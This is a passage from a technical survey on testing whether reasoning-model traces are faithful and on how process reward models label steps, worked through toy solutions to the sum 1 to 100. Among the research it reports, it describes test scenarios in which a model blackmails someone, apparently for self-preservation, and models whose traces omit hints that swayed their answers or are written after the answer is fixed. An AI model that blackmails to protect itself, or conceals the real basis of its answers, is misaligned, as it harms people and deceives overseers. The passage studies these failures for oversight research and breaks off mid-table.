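On this view, trace 5 belongs with trace 1 despite having two errors, because it also pairs numbers from opposite ends. A scorer that gives credit for the main idea still has to check the steps. Trace 6 belongs in the same group because its text contains the pairing idea, whether or not the model used it to find the answer.

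## The view that sameness is the same underlying computation

On the computation view, two traces are the same if the same process inside the model produced the answer. Traces 1 and 6 therefore count as different even though their text is identical, because in trace 6 the model had recalled 5050. Every test of faithfulness relies on some version of this view, because a trace can reflect what led to an answer only if there is a fact about what led to it.

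Taken literally, though, the view is too strict to be useful. A language model's internal state at each word depends only on its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the text so far, including the prompt. Chance enters only when the model picks the next word. If one model writes trace 1 twice in reply to the same prompt, it goes through the same internal states both times, apart from rounding errors. Trace 6 must therefore come from a different model, such as one that had memorized the sum, or from a different prompt, such as one that mentioned 5050. Changing a single word also changes the states that follow, so for one model and one prompt, requiring exactly the same computation is equivalent to requiring the same text. Grouping differently worded traces by computation therefore requires deciding which internal differences to ignore.

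### Grouping solutions by active neurons

Chen, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *SliceGraph*, made one such choice. They sampled 64 solutions to each problem and recorded which neurons, the small units that make up a model's layers, were most active as the model wrote. They then grouped the solutions in four steps:

1. Cut each solution into slices of 256 tokens.
2. Link two slices if each is among the six slices most similar to the other. Similarity is the number of neurons active in both slices, divided by the number active in either. If two slices have 500 active neurons each and share 250, their similarity is 250/750, or a third.
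3. Find blocks of slices that would stay connected without any one of their members. These should correspond to pieces of reasoning that several solutions share.
4. Group the correct solutions into families according to which blocks they pass through. Rare blocks count for more, while order and repeat visits do not count.

The study tested three models, with 4 or 8 billion parameters, on 318 problems from mathematics competitions and a graduate-level science test, giving 954 combinations of problem and model. Of these, 834 had enough correct solutions to compare. In 816 combinations (85.5% of the 954), correct solutions with the same answer fell into more than one family. On average, 76.6% of pairs of correct solutions were in different families.

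The method splits nearly everything it can, so some of the splitting may come from its settings. Halving the setting that controls how finely it divides solutions lowered the share of pairs in different families from 76.6% to 36.5%, and doubling it raised the share to 91.5%. Chen and colleagues also built the blocks from 32 of the solutions and used them to sort the other 32. In 91% of cases the second half still split into several families, but these agreed poorly with the families from the full sample (typically 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1). The links were far more clustered than in randomly rewired graphs, so the method detects some structure. The evidence that correct solutions differ internally is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular number of families.

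Two annotators then judged whether pairs of solutions used the same high-level strategy, without knowing which families they came from. For pairs from the same family, one annotator reached a clear verdict on 36 and saw the same strategy in 34 of those. For the 31 pairs from different families, this annotator saw different strategies in 10, the same strategy in 11, and was unsure about the other 10. The reported 47.6% rate of different strategies is 10 of the 21 clear verdicts, and with so few pairs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 68%. The annotators saw only the beginning, middle and end of long solutions, so they may have missed some differences.

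Even so, two solutions can share a main idea, such as a textbook strategy, but differ in computation, with quite different neurons active. An overseer who counted families would probably report more ways of solving a problem than a mathematician would.

When the researchers linked slices by the meaning of their words instead of by comparing neurons, the method produced a usable graph for only 21 of the 954 combinations. The researchers think this is because the software rates all text about the same problem as too similar.

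### How researchers test faithfulness

SliceGraph can show that two solutions used different neurons, but not whether either text describes what the model did. Researchers use faithfulness tests to try to find that out, usually by changing something and checking whether the answer changes. Each test relies on an assumption about what other ways the model had to reach the answer.

| Test | What the tester does | What counts against the trace | Assumption about other routes |
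|---|---|---|---|
| Planted hint | Adds a hint that changes the model's answer | The trace doesn't mention the hint | The model had no other reason for its answer that the trace could honestly give |
| Truncation | Cuts the trace short and asks for the answer | The answer stays the same | The model could not finish the work without writing it out |
| Corruption | Puts an error into a step | The answer stays the same | The model could not repair the step or go around it |
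| Paraphrase | Rewords the trace | The answer changes | Rewording leaves the route in the text intact |
| Resampling | Removes a step and lets the model continue many times | The mix of answers stays the same | Without the step, the model would often end up elsewhere |

*The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) dates the hint test to 2023, when Miles Turpin and colleagues used biased example problems to sway models' answers and found that the traces did not always match what drove those answers. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues (not the group behind SliceGraph) found similar omissions in models trained to reason at length. Reinforcement learning made those models more faithful at first, but the improvement levelled off before they mentioned hints reliably.

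More recent results depend heavily on the kind of hint and on who judges the trace. In *Lie to Me* (2026), a Claude Sonnet model judged whether traces from open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) acknowledged the hint. The rate was 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency, 53.9% for sycophancy, which also relies on social pressure, and 79.4% for hints involving unethical information. A second scoring method put the rate for sycophancy at 97.3%, so the choice of judge can determine whether a model appears faithful about half the time or nearly always.

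Truncation and corruption became standard tests after Tamera Lanham and colleagues showed in 2023 that both can lower accuracy, which suggests that at least some of the text helps produce the answer. In a current version of these tests, *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts one step, deletes everything after it, and measures how the prediction changes. It uses only traces with correct answers, to avoid mistaking an inability to solve the problem for unfaithfulness. Paraphrasing checks for the opposite failure. If rewording a trace changes the answer, the model depended on something in the wording that a reader would not recognize as reasoning.

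Factors unrelated to reasoning can distort these tests. Many benchmark solutions end with a line such as "The answer is 24", and Garcia suspected that corruption tests mostly detect that line. Corrupting the last third of such solutions to grade-school problems lowered a small Qwen model's accuracy by 76 percentage points. When Garcia first deleted only the answer line, the same kind of corruption lowered accuracy by 4 points. In another test, the steps were correct but the last line gave a wrong answer. Models with 7 billion parameters got almost every question wrong, while a 32-billion-parameter model followed the wrong line only about 1% of the time. So a step can look important because a small model copies an answer from it, even if the model did its reasoning elsewhere.

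Resampling avoids artificial text. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied test scenarios in which a model blackmails someone, apparently to protect itself. They cut the trace just before a sentence, let the model continue 100 times, and compared the outcomes with those that followed the original sentence. Models often bring a removed idea back later, so the researchers also repeated the procedure until the idea did not return, and measured the effect only in those traces.

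Sentences about self-preservation were easy to remove, usually within four rounds, and removing them barely changed how often the model chose blackmail. Removing sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect. Inserting handwritten sentences against blackmail did little, but sentences with the same meaning that the model produced on resampling sometimes eliminated it. Models seem to ignore or overwrite text that doesn't fit, so a corruption test may show no effect simply because the inserted error looked out of place.

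### When the model has a second valid route

Suppose a tester takes trace 1, changes "each pair adds up to 101" to "each pair adds up to 102", and deletes the lines after it. A model that relied entirely on the text would answer 5100. A better model might detect the error, multiply 100 by the average instead, and answer 5050. Because the corrupted step didn't change the answer, the test counts the original trace as unfaithful.

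But the model may well have found 5050 by pairing the first time, even though the test shows that it could reach the answer without that step. Similarly, a commuter who would have caught the bus if the train had been cancelled still took the train.

The error can be large. Suppose the model used pairing in every original run, but switches to averaging in 90% of the runs where someone corrupts a step. Accuracy then drops by only 10 points, and the step looks almost irrelevant. We should expect this more often with capable models and easy questions, because more methods are available. Corrupting a step in trace 6 would also leave the answer unchanged, because the model already has the answer. The test therefore can't distinguish a model that has another method from one whose trace had nothing to do with its answer.

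Resampling has the same limitation. If we remove the pairing idea and every continuation uses averaging instead, all the answers are still 5050, so the measured effect of the idea is zero. Discarding continuations in which pairing returns doesn't help, because averaging is a different method and those continuations are kept. This may partly explain why *Thought Anchors* (2025) found that sentences that made plans or dealt with uncertainty influenced the outcome more than sentences that carried out calculations. When a calculation is removed, the model can usually redo it and get the same number, whereas a new plan may lead to a different answer.

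Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, tried to close off one alternative. Corrupting the text leaves the model's knowledge intact, so they trained the model to forget the content of a step and then asked for the answer without a trace. If the answer changed while the model's other abilities survived, they concluded that the step was faithful. If it stayed the same, there were three possible explanations:

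- the training had not erased the route that the model really used;
- the model had several valid routes, and losing one made little difference;
- the trace was unfaithful.

They therefore treat their score as a lower bound on faithfulness. This is the right reading of any such test, including corruption and resampling, because a changed answer is evidence that the step mattered, but an unchanged answer is only weak evidence that it didn't.

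Models also take second routes to an answer when nothing has been tampered with. *GRACE* (2026) tests models on reasoning from a given text and calls a step unfaithful if it departs from that text, which is a different sense of the word. Of the traces with at least one such step, 49.5% still reached the right answer. In one example, the model ignored the text and used something it had memorized, which happened to agree with the expected answer. In another, the model made mistakes, partly recognized them, and corrected its conclusion.

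Testers can reduce the problem by first asking the question without any trace, as Garcia recommends. If the model does just as well, its answers will survive corruption whatever the trace contributed, so the test can't show whether the trace mattered. On 60 artificial problems that the model usually failed without a trace, Garcia found that corrupting the early steps lowered accuracy by 77 points, so the text clearly mattered. This control identifies trace 6 and every other case where the model can answer unaided, but it doesn't detect a second route that the model can only follow by writing it out.

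It also helps to read what the model writes after the corruption. In *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a judge records whether the model openly corrected a misleading insertion or continued without mentioning it. A model that writes "that should be 101" and then reaches 5050 shows that it was following the pairing argument. One that leaves 102 in place and still answers 5050 is more suspect, though it may only have switched methods without saying so.

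### Answers that form before the text reaches them

Another approach is to look inside the model during the original run, instead of asking what it would have done otherwise. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) tried to predict a model's eventual yes-or-no answer from its internal state just before it began its trace. A successful prediction would suggest something like trace 6, where the answer comes before the reasoning.

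In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested nine open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on seven benchmarks of mathematics, logic, planning, science and general knowledge. After each step of a trace, they estimated the probability the model's internal state gave to the correct answer, and counted the model as committed if this exceeded 0.3. They also checked whether the correct answer had appeared in the text yet. Their main measure is the share of steps at which these two checks agree.

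In trace 6, the model would be committed to 5050 from the start, but the number appears only in the last line, so the checks would agree on one line out of four. If the model in trace 1 really worked out the answer in the last line, the checks would agree on all four. Unlike the other tests, this one could in principle distinguish the two traces.

Across all models and benchmarks, the checks agreed on 61.9% of steps, though averages for individual combinations of model and benchmark ranged from 4.4% to 91.6%. Of 168,302 recorded mismatches, 58.0% were steps the paper calls "confabulated", during which the probability of the answer hardly changed. The paper interprets these steps as text the model writes after its answer is fixed.

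To test this interpretation, the researchers cut traces at such a step and asked for the answer. Accuracy was 7.8 points higher than after a cut at a random step, and 2.8 points higher than after a cut one or two steps away. The second comparison is more informative, because they chose the step where the answer was most probable, and a random cut would often remove more of the reasoning. Replacing the text of these steps with text from other traces changed accuracy by only 0.2 points, compared with about 2 points for other steps.

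The results varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Cutting at a confabulated step rather than a nearby one helped on tasks with simple answers, but made no measurable difference on competition mathematics or on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. On one set of logic problems, replacing the text of confabulated steps lowered accuracy by 8.8 points, so some steps labeled "confabulated" had helped the model reach correct answers.

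The label also applies whether or not the answer formed early. It covers any mismatch during which the probability stays flat, including cases where the correct answer is already in the text but the internal signal is weak. About 85% of the confabulated steps came from traces in which the model had not committed at least two steps before the text stated the answer. The 58.0% figure is therefore not the share of mismatches in which a model knew the answer well in advance. The paper's finding that traces are least faithful where they help most depends on a single planning benchmark. Removing that benchmark changes the correlation from −0.42 to +0.09.

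There is also some doubt about what the internal signal measures. In one of the paper's examples, a model uses a standard inequality to show that an expression is at least 16. The signal for 16 stays at zero during this step and jumps to 1 only when the model writes "Therefore, the minimum value is 16." The signal seems to have detected the number the model was about to write, not the point at which the model had worked it out.

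Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested for this directly in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*. They used artificial problems with several candidate answers and looked at the point just before the model first named a wrong candidate, when it had not yet named the right one. They trained one probe (a small program that reads internal states) to predict the next candidate the model would name, and another to predict its final answer. With a small Qwen model, the first probe was right 96.6% of the time and the second 22.1%, hardly better than the 18.6% expected from guessing.

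This doesn't explain away every early answer. When Han and colleagues tested another Qwen model on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, the final answer was easier to read than the next candidate. They changed the model, the task and the type of probe at once, so it is unclear which change made the difference.

The evidence for early answers is strongest on questions that mostly require recall. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma et al., 2026) studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. It compared a probe with a separate language model that read only the trace and tried to tell which answer it had reached. On easy questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the probe could predict the answer long before the separate model could. One example is close to a real case of trace 6. When asked what the term "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 was over 90% confident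 from the start, but it wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

On GPQA, DeepSeek-R1's probe started near chance and improved at almost the same rate as the reader. For GPT-OSS, the probe's and reader's rates differed more, though still less than on the easy questions. With smaller models, Garcia likewise found signs of early commitment in fewer than 5% of cases.

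### What an incomplete trace can still reveal

A trace can leave things out and still be a useful guide to what the model did. On one Python question, DeepSeek-R1 first leaned towards the answer for Python 2 and became about 90% confident in it. It then wrote that the question was about Python 3, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same point, so someone reading only the text would have seen the model change its mind.

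Boppana and colleagues looked for this pattern across DeepSeek-R1's traces on MMLU. Backtracking, reconsideration and sudden realizations were about half as common per step in traces where the model was confident throughout (2.0% of steps, compared with 4.5%). This suggests that such remarks usually express real uncertainty, although easy questions might produce both high confidence and fewer remarks. Matching individual remarks to shifts in confidence gave mixed results, so an overseer can't rely on a single "wait" to tell when a model changed its mind.

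Hints can also affect a model's reasoning when the model doesn't mention them. Macar and colleagues told a model that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer, and selected 40 traces that gave this answer without mentioning the professor. They then removed the hint from the question, pasted longer and longer openings of these traces after it, and let the model continue. The more of a trace they pasted, the more often the model gave the professor's answer, usually without a sudden jump at any one sentence.

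The written steps therefore carried the hint's influence without revealing where it came from. The model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had seen the hint. An overseer might notice nothing in a single trace, but could see the difference by comparing many traces written with and without the hint.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that when a trace doesn't mention a hint, this often shows only that the trace is incomplete. The researchers sampled each question many times and measured how often at least one trace in a group acknowledged the hint. When the hint came from a professor, this happened in nearly 90% of groups of 16 for one small Gemma model, but in less than 50% for two other models. For hints hidden in metadata or in a pattern of black squares, taking more samples barely increased the rate.

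This is a good reason not to treat every omission as concealment, but it gives limited reassurance to someone who reads one trace at a time. If each trace had the same 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 90% of groups of 16 would contain a mention, even though most individual traces would leave it out.

How much an omission matters depends on what the overseer wants to know. In the blackmail scenarios, the sentences about self-preservation were a poor guide to why the model acted, but the sentences that set out the plan affected what it did next. An overseer who wanted to prevent the blackmail could act on the plan without knowing the motive, but the same trace could badly mislead someone studying the model's motives.

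A trace also doesn't have to be faithful to be useful to the model. Across five of the models Li and colleagues tested, average accuracy was 27.0% for direct answers and 68.6% with a trace. Even the scrambled traces in Puduppully and colleagues' experiment helped.

An overseer who suspects that a model recalled 5050 could ask for the sum from 1 to 138, which is much less famous. If the model pairs off the numbers and writes 69 × 139 = 9591, it can evidently use the method in trace 1. That would be useful to know before giving it the next sum, even if the overseer never finds out how it got 5050.

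## Do step labels treat unusual valid routes fairly?

A step-level reward model learns from labeled steps, without being given a definition of sameness, so whoever makes the labels decides which differences the model will ignore. Trace 4 is a good test of that decision because its first line, k = [k(k+1) − (k−1)k]/2, is a valid but unusual way to start adding up numbers.

| Who or what makes the label | What the label depends on | What it ignores | When an unusual valid step loses |
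|---|---|---|---|
| People | Whether the step is correct and reasonable | Wording, choice of route | The labeller does not see its point |
| Sampled continuations | How often a model reaches the right answer from there | Everything that leaves the success rate unchanged | The model cannot finish the route |
| A judge model | Whether another model accepts the step | Wording and route, if the judge can follow them | The judge cannot follow it |
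| A formal solver | Whether the step follows from the stated premises | Wording, choice of route | Nobody can translate it into the solver's language |

### Labels from people

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Labellers called a step neutral if it was correct, reasonable, appropriate in context and easy to verify, and positive if it also made progress towards the solution. They called every other step negative. They knew the final answer but had no reference solution that could steer them towards one path.

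As written, these rules are fair to telescoping. The identity takes one line of algebra to verify, and a labeller who knows the trick would label it positive. One who doesn't see how it helps might label it neutral, or even judge it unreasonable and label it negative. The neutral label limits the harm from such misjudgments, because the researchers could decide later how to count it, and counting it as positive gave the best results. Counting it that way also avoids penalising the restated line in trace 2, which is correct but makes no progress.

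The resulting scorer often picked out correct solutions to problems that the model generating the solutions solved only a few percent of the time. So a rare solution could still score well, although a rare success does not necessarily take an unusual route. The labellers also saw few successful solutions by any route, with only 14.2% ending correctly, because the researchers mostly chose convincing wrong ones.

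An earlier rule for human labels was less clear about what it measured, because it combined whether a step was correct with whether it could still lead to the right answer. *AutoPRM* (2024) traces the rule to the 2022 study by Uesato and colleagues, in which annotators looked for the first step that was either incorrect or made the right answer impossible to reach without revising that step.

### Labels from sampled continuations

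Human labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaces them with an automatic method that uses only the second question. It defines a step's quality as "its potential to deduce the correct answer". A model continues from the step several times (eight in the main dataset), and a program compares each final answer with the known one. The soft label is the share of continuations that reach the correct answer. The hard label is 1 if at least one does, and 0 otherwise.

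Suppose the counts for two steps are as follows (they are invented):

| Step | Valid? | Right answers out of 8 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace 4: k = [k(k+1) − (k−1)k]/2 | Yes | 2 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Trace 5: "Each pair adds up to 100" | No | 6 | 0.75 | 1 |

The model rarely reaches 5050 from the identity, but it usually does from the false line, either by correcting the mistake or by making a second one that cancels it. The soft label therefore ranks the false step above the valid one. The hard label gives both steps a 1, which is fairer to trace 4 but fails to flag the false step in trace 5. Because this sum is so famous, a real model might recall 5050 from any starting point, and then every step in all six traces would score 1.

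Even the hard label can be wrong for trace 4. If the true success rate after the identity is 25%, all eight continuations will fail about 10% of the time, and the valid step will get a 0. At a true rate of 5%, this happens 66% of the time. The false line, with a true rate of 75%, would get a 0 about once in 65,000 attempts. With more continuations, fewer valid steps would get a 0, but so would fewer false ones. When Wang and colleagues labelled 160 steps by hand, the hard labels from four continuations were right 86% of the time. Accuracy fell with more continuations, which they attributed to false positives.

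Some researchers use a stricter rule. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), which trains models to write software tests, accepts an opening step only if at least half of the continuations succeed. Under that rule, the identity in trace 4 would count as wrong. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) treats positive labels with few successful continuations as the noisiest. It calls a step reliable only if a single continuation is likely enough to reach the right answer, so a valid step is unreliable by definition if the model can't complete the solution from it.

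Some evidence counts against a high threshold. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tried thresholds from 1/8 to 7/8 in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, and their scorers got worse as the threshold rose. They recommend accepting any step from which at least one continuation succeeds.

*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) addresses a different weakness, the small sample of eight continuations. At a true success rate of 25%, about one set of eight in five would contain no successes or at least four. The paper therefore trains on the count, "2 out of 8", instead of treating 0.25 as exact. This should help with noise, but noise doesn't explain why trace 5 ranks ahead of trace 4. If the true rates are 25% for trace 4 and 75% for trace 5, a million continuations would give the same ranking.

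### Valid, or likely to succeed?

The ranking arises because the labels measure whether a step is likely to lead to the answer, not whether it is valid. Zhang and colleagues use "PRM" only for a model that scores validity, and call a model that predicts success a value model. By these definitions, a scorer trained on sampled labels is close to a value model.

The two kinds of score should also be combined differently across steps. If each score is the probability that one step is valid, it makes sense to multiply them or take the minimum. But if each is a forecast of the final result, multiplying them counts the same chance of success several times. Taking the minimum would leave trace 4 with the 0.25 from its first line, even after later lines had shown that the route worked. Zhang and colleagues found that scorers trained on sampled labels did best when only the last score counted, while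 the opposite held for scorers trained on human or judge labels.

Using the last score treats trace 4 fairly, because the answer has appeared by its last line and the forecast should be close to 1. But the same is true of trace 5, so the overseer is judging the answer again.

Sampled labels have one advantage for unusual routes: they require a known answer but no known solution, so any route gets credit if the model can follow it to the right answer. In Math-Shepherd, a 13-billion-parameter model's sampled labels matched human labels 85.0% of the time, while methods that compared each step with reference solutions reached at most 75.6%.

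### How well do sampled labels separate right from wrong steps?

Zhang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter scorers on different kinds of labels and gave them two tests. In the first, the scorer chose among eight solutions to each problem. In the second, it had to find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there was none. The second test's score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the scorer's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones. The last two columns show these accuracies for one set of olympiad problems.

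| Training labels | Right answer chosen from 8 | F1, average of four sets | Olympiad: correct solutions accepted | Olympiad: first errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled, Math-Shepherd's data | 64.3% | 28.9 | 93.8% | 7.4% |
| Sampled, their own data | 65.9% | 40.1 | 41.3% | 12.7% |
| Judge model | 65.3% | 46.5 | 97.1% | 24.7% |
| People | 64.9% | 56.5 | 87.3% | 35.7% |

The human labels gave the best F1, even though they were the fewest and covered only one of the four problem sets. The scorers differed very little in how well they chose answers, and a simple majority vote (66.2%) beat every scorer in the table.

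The most worrying result is that one scorer accepted only 41.3% of the fully correct olympiad solutions, although it accepted 91.2% of correct solutions to grade-school problems. We would expect this if the model that made the labels often failed to reach the right answer from valid steps on hard problems. That can't be the whole explanation, because the scorer trained on Math-Shepherd's sampled labels had the opposite fault and accepted nearly every solution. The test also doesn't record which solutions took unusual routes, so we can't tell whether those were wrongly rejected more often.

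*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (Lee, Hong and Lee, 2026) examined the scores of individual steps. On competition problems, a scorer trained on sampled labels showed "almost no separation" between right and wrong steps. The distance between the two sets of scores was 0.092 on a scale from 0 to 1. The scorer would still rank a random right step above a random wrong one 75.9% of the time, which is better than the 50% expected by chance. The paper also counted every step after the first error as wrong, which would blur the separation for any scorer.

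Their alternative needs no continuations. It measures how much a step changes the probability a model gives to the right answer, compared with some wrong ones:

score = [log p(right answer, given the step) − log p(right answer)] − the average of the same difference over the wrong answers

For example, if a step raises the probability of 5050 from 20% to 40% and lowers that of 5000 from 10% to 5%, its score is log 2 + log 2, or about 1.39. Without the second part of the formula, the trained scorer ranked right steps above wrong ones 41.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

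With the full formula, labelling took 84% less time than sampling. The distance between right and wrong steps rose to 0.135. The paper describes the increase as about 80%, but its figures give 47%. The ranking hardly changed, at 76.5%.

The new score still measures movement towards the answer. If a model doesn't recognize the identity in trace 4, its probabilities will barely change, and the step will score about 0. The restated line in trace 2 would also score about 0, so the method can't distinguish an unfamiliar idea from padding.

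Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, trained a scorer on Math-Shepherd's solutions, using only whether each final answer was right instead of the sampled labels. The scorer estimates the probability that each partial trace contains an error. During training, they combined these estimates into one prediction for the whole trace, giving more weight to the higher ones. For estimates of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the combined value is 0.44, compared with a plain average of 0.30. Average F1 was 40.2 with this method and 27.8 with the sampled labels.

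Removing information produced a large gain here, and it should help trace 4. Because that trace's answer is right, training lowers the estimated error for every line, even if another model could rarely have finished from there. Trace 5 gets the same benefit, though. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that right answers with flawed reasoning break their main assumption, and that their scorers still perform worse than those trained on human step labels.

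*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) also directly addresses wrong steps that receive good labels. It lowers the label of a wrong step when the success came from a later correction, then uses the scorer to revise doubtful labels during training. Together, these changes raised average F1 by up to 27 points.

Step labels are more accurate in some settings. In the study of software tests, reviewers kept 404 of 450 labels made by a sampling method and corrected the other 46. But reviewers who start from existing labels may let doubtful ones stand, so the 90% agreement probably overstates the labels' accuracy.

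### Asking a judge model

A judge model reads a step and labels it correct or incorrect, so the label doesn't depend on anyone being able to finish the route. *ScalePRM* (2025) produces labels this way without human annotation or known answers. Gadetsky and colleagues insert markers for "correct" and "incorrect" after the steps and use the probabilities a language model gives to each marker, instead of asking for a verdict.

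Judge labels and sampled labels often disagree. Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions for which both methods put the first error in the same place, about 40% of the data. A scorer trained on this subset found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge labels. But the filter would tend to remove solutions like trace 4, where a judge accepts a step from which the model can't finish the solution. The scorer would not learn to penalize such routes, but it would see few examples of them.

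Judges are less reliable when they also have to decide whether a step is useful. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains models that answer questions by searching for documents. People agreed with its judge model on 84% of step labels in a sample of 50 traces. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the judge's agreement with a more capable model was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer but only 0.12 for reasoning steps. The paper attributes the low agreement to the subjectivity of deciding whether a thought adds "new useful information". The 0.12 is a rough figure because reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the comparison, but this decision should be hardest when the first step is unfamiliar.

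### Rewarding any new valid deduction

A formal solver can replace this judgement with a definition. Ali, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Novel Deductions*, trained models on logic puzzles and had them write each step both in English and as a formal statement. A solver called Z3, which determines whether a set of statements can all be true together, then checks each formal statement. A step is valid if it is consistent with the clues and the general rules of the puzzle and follows from them. A valid step is novel if it passes three more tests:

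- it doesn't follow from the general rules alone;
- it doesn't just repeat a clue;
- it doesn't follow from the earlier accepted steps and the general rules.

Two models can solve a puzzle through different deductions and both earn the reward, while padding earns none. This is close to ideal for an overseer who wants to accept unusual routes but ignore restatements, and it requires neither a reference solution nor an estimate of each model's chances of finishing.

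The reward also includes credit for a right final answer and for steps that are consistent with it, and a penalty for contradictions. If the final answer is wrong, the rewards and penalties for steps count half. These are the shares of logic-grid puzzles that the models solved completely:

| Model | Reward for answers only (better of two prompts) | Full reward | Full reward without novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
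| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.6% | 54.0% | 19.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 67.3% | 73.7% | 61.4% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 49.0% | 55.7% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.9% | 77.9% | 69.4% |

The full reward also did best on law-school admission questions and on puzzles about truth-tellers and liars. Without the novelty term, three of the four models did worse than with a reward for answers alone, so rewarding consistency and penalizing contradictions isn't enough. The novelty term also made successful traces shorter. For Qwen3-4B-Thinking, they averaged 22 steps with the term and 35 without.

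Under this definition, the reward is neutral between routes but, oddly, depends on how a model divides a route into steps. Suppose three people live in three houses, and a model has deduced that Bob lives in House 2 and that Alice doesn't live in House 3. The next line, "Alice lives in House 1", is not novel, because it follows from those two deductions and the rule of one person per house. A model that skipped the line about House 3 would get credit for that line.

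The definition doesn't carry over to ordinary mathematics either. Every true line in the sum from 1 to 100 follows from the rules of arithmetic, so if those are the general rules, no line in trace 1 or trace 4 is novel. Someone would have to decide which facts a trace can use without proof and which it must derive.

Even for puzzles, the solver relies on the model's own translation of the clues. Ali and colleagues check that the translated clues are consistent and have only one solution, but a mistranslation can pass that check, and the solver would then accept deductions from the wrong puzzle. On the largest grids, 64.1% of the traces from Qwen3-4B-Thinking passed the solver's consistency check, but only 20.4% of the solutions were right.

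Where a formal check is possible, it has an advantage over any learned scorer. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that a program can check a formal condition directly, while a PRM only predicts whether a step is good, which leaves it open to reward hacking. However, most reasoning traces don't come with such conditions.

### Why search needs forecasts

The case for scoring the chance of success is strongest when a model is still looking for an answer. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes a common method called beam search. A model might write eight partial solutions, keep the two with the best scores, extend each in four ways, and repeat. This method must discard most partial solutions, including many valid ones.

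Validity is a poor guide to which steps to keep, because a model can write true sentences indefinitely without solving the problem. Early in Lightman and colleagues' project, when labellers chose among alternative next steps, solutions often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made no progress.

Going by the invented counts above, eight more attempts from the false line in trace 5 would give about six right answers, while eight from the identity in trace 4 would give about two. Someone who only wants the total is better off continuing from the false line.

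*Rewarding Progress* (2024) argues that it is better to score a step by how much it changes the chance of success. A search that ranks steps only by the chance of success afterwards may keep a bad step because it started from a promising position. The paper also suggests measuring the change with a separate model, called a prover. This could make a big difference to trace 4. Suppose the original model succeeds half the time before writing anything. Its chance of success drops to 0.25 after the identity, so the identity looks like a step backwards. But a prover that can telescope might go from 0.4 to 0.8 after the same line. The prover has to be chosen with care, since one that always succeeded would show no progress for any step.

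Lee and colleagues included labels of this kind in their comparison, adding a prover's progress to the original model's success rate. These labels had an average F1 of 36.6, compared with 27.7 for ordinary sampled labels. Measuring progress seems to help with finding errors as well as with search, although the labels still depend on what some model can do.

Dropping trace 4 from a search does little harm if another route reaches 5050. But using the same score as a training reward would teach the model to avoid telescoping and to write that each pair adds up to 100. An overseer who can obtain both kinds of score should therefore use the forecast for search and validity for training. Comparing the scores is also useful, because if a careful judge rejects a step from which the model usually reaches the right answer, that step may be the first of two errors that cancel.

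## Do step-level reward models ignore harmless changes and catch errors?

One way to test which differences a trained scorer ignores is to change a trace and score it again. If the change leaves the reasoning as good as before, the score should stay the same (invariance). If the change breaks the reasoning, the score should fall (sensitivity). A scorer needs both properties, because one that gave every trace 0.9 would be invariant but would not detect any errors.

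He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification*, state these demands precisely for causal reasoning, where a derivation turns one expression about causes and effects into another by fixed rules. Their four demands also apply to the sum from 1 to 100:

| Demand | Example |
|---|---|
| The same score after a harmless change of notation | Writing 101 × 50 instead of 50 × 101 |
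| The same score when independent steps change places | Swapping the middle lines of trace 1 |
| Similar scores for different valid derivations | Traces 1, 3 and 4 |
| A lower score when a step breaks a rule | Changing 101 to 100 in trace 1 |

The third requirement is for similar rather than identical scores because valid derivations can differ in length and readability, which He and colleagues also want the score to reflect.

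### Restated steps, reordered steps and words of confidence

Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, tested invariance on 4,687 traces. A Llama model wrote solutions to 1,000 mathematics problems, then put an error into the middle of about half of them, so that they ended in a wrong answer. The researchers altered the traces in three ways:

- They added steps that restate earlier ones.
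- They moved steps around, using a program that tracks variables and definitions to avoid breaking dependencies.
- They added phrases such as "clearly" and "by definition" to the steps.

These changes should not affect whether the answer is right, so the study treats any effect on the score as a fault. It measures the inflation rate, which is the share of traces whose score rises by more than 10% of its original value. It also measures lost correlation, which is how much the correlation between scores and right answers falls after the change. If every score rose by 0.1, many would count as inflated, but no correlation would be lost.

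| Scorer | Correlation before | Lost, restated steps | Lost, reordered steps | Inflated, restated steps | Inflated, reordered steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
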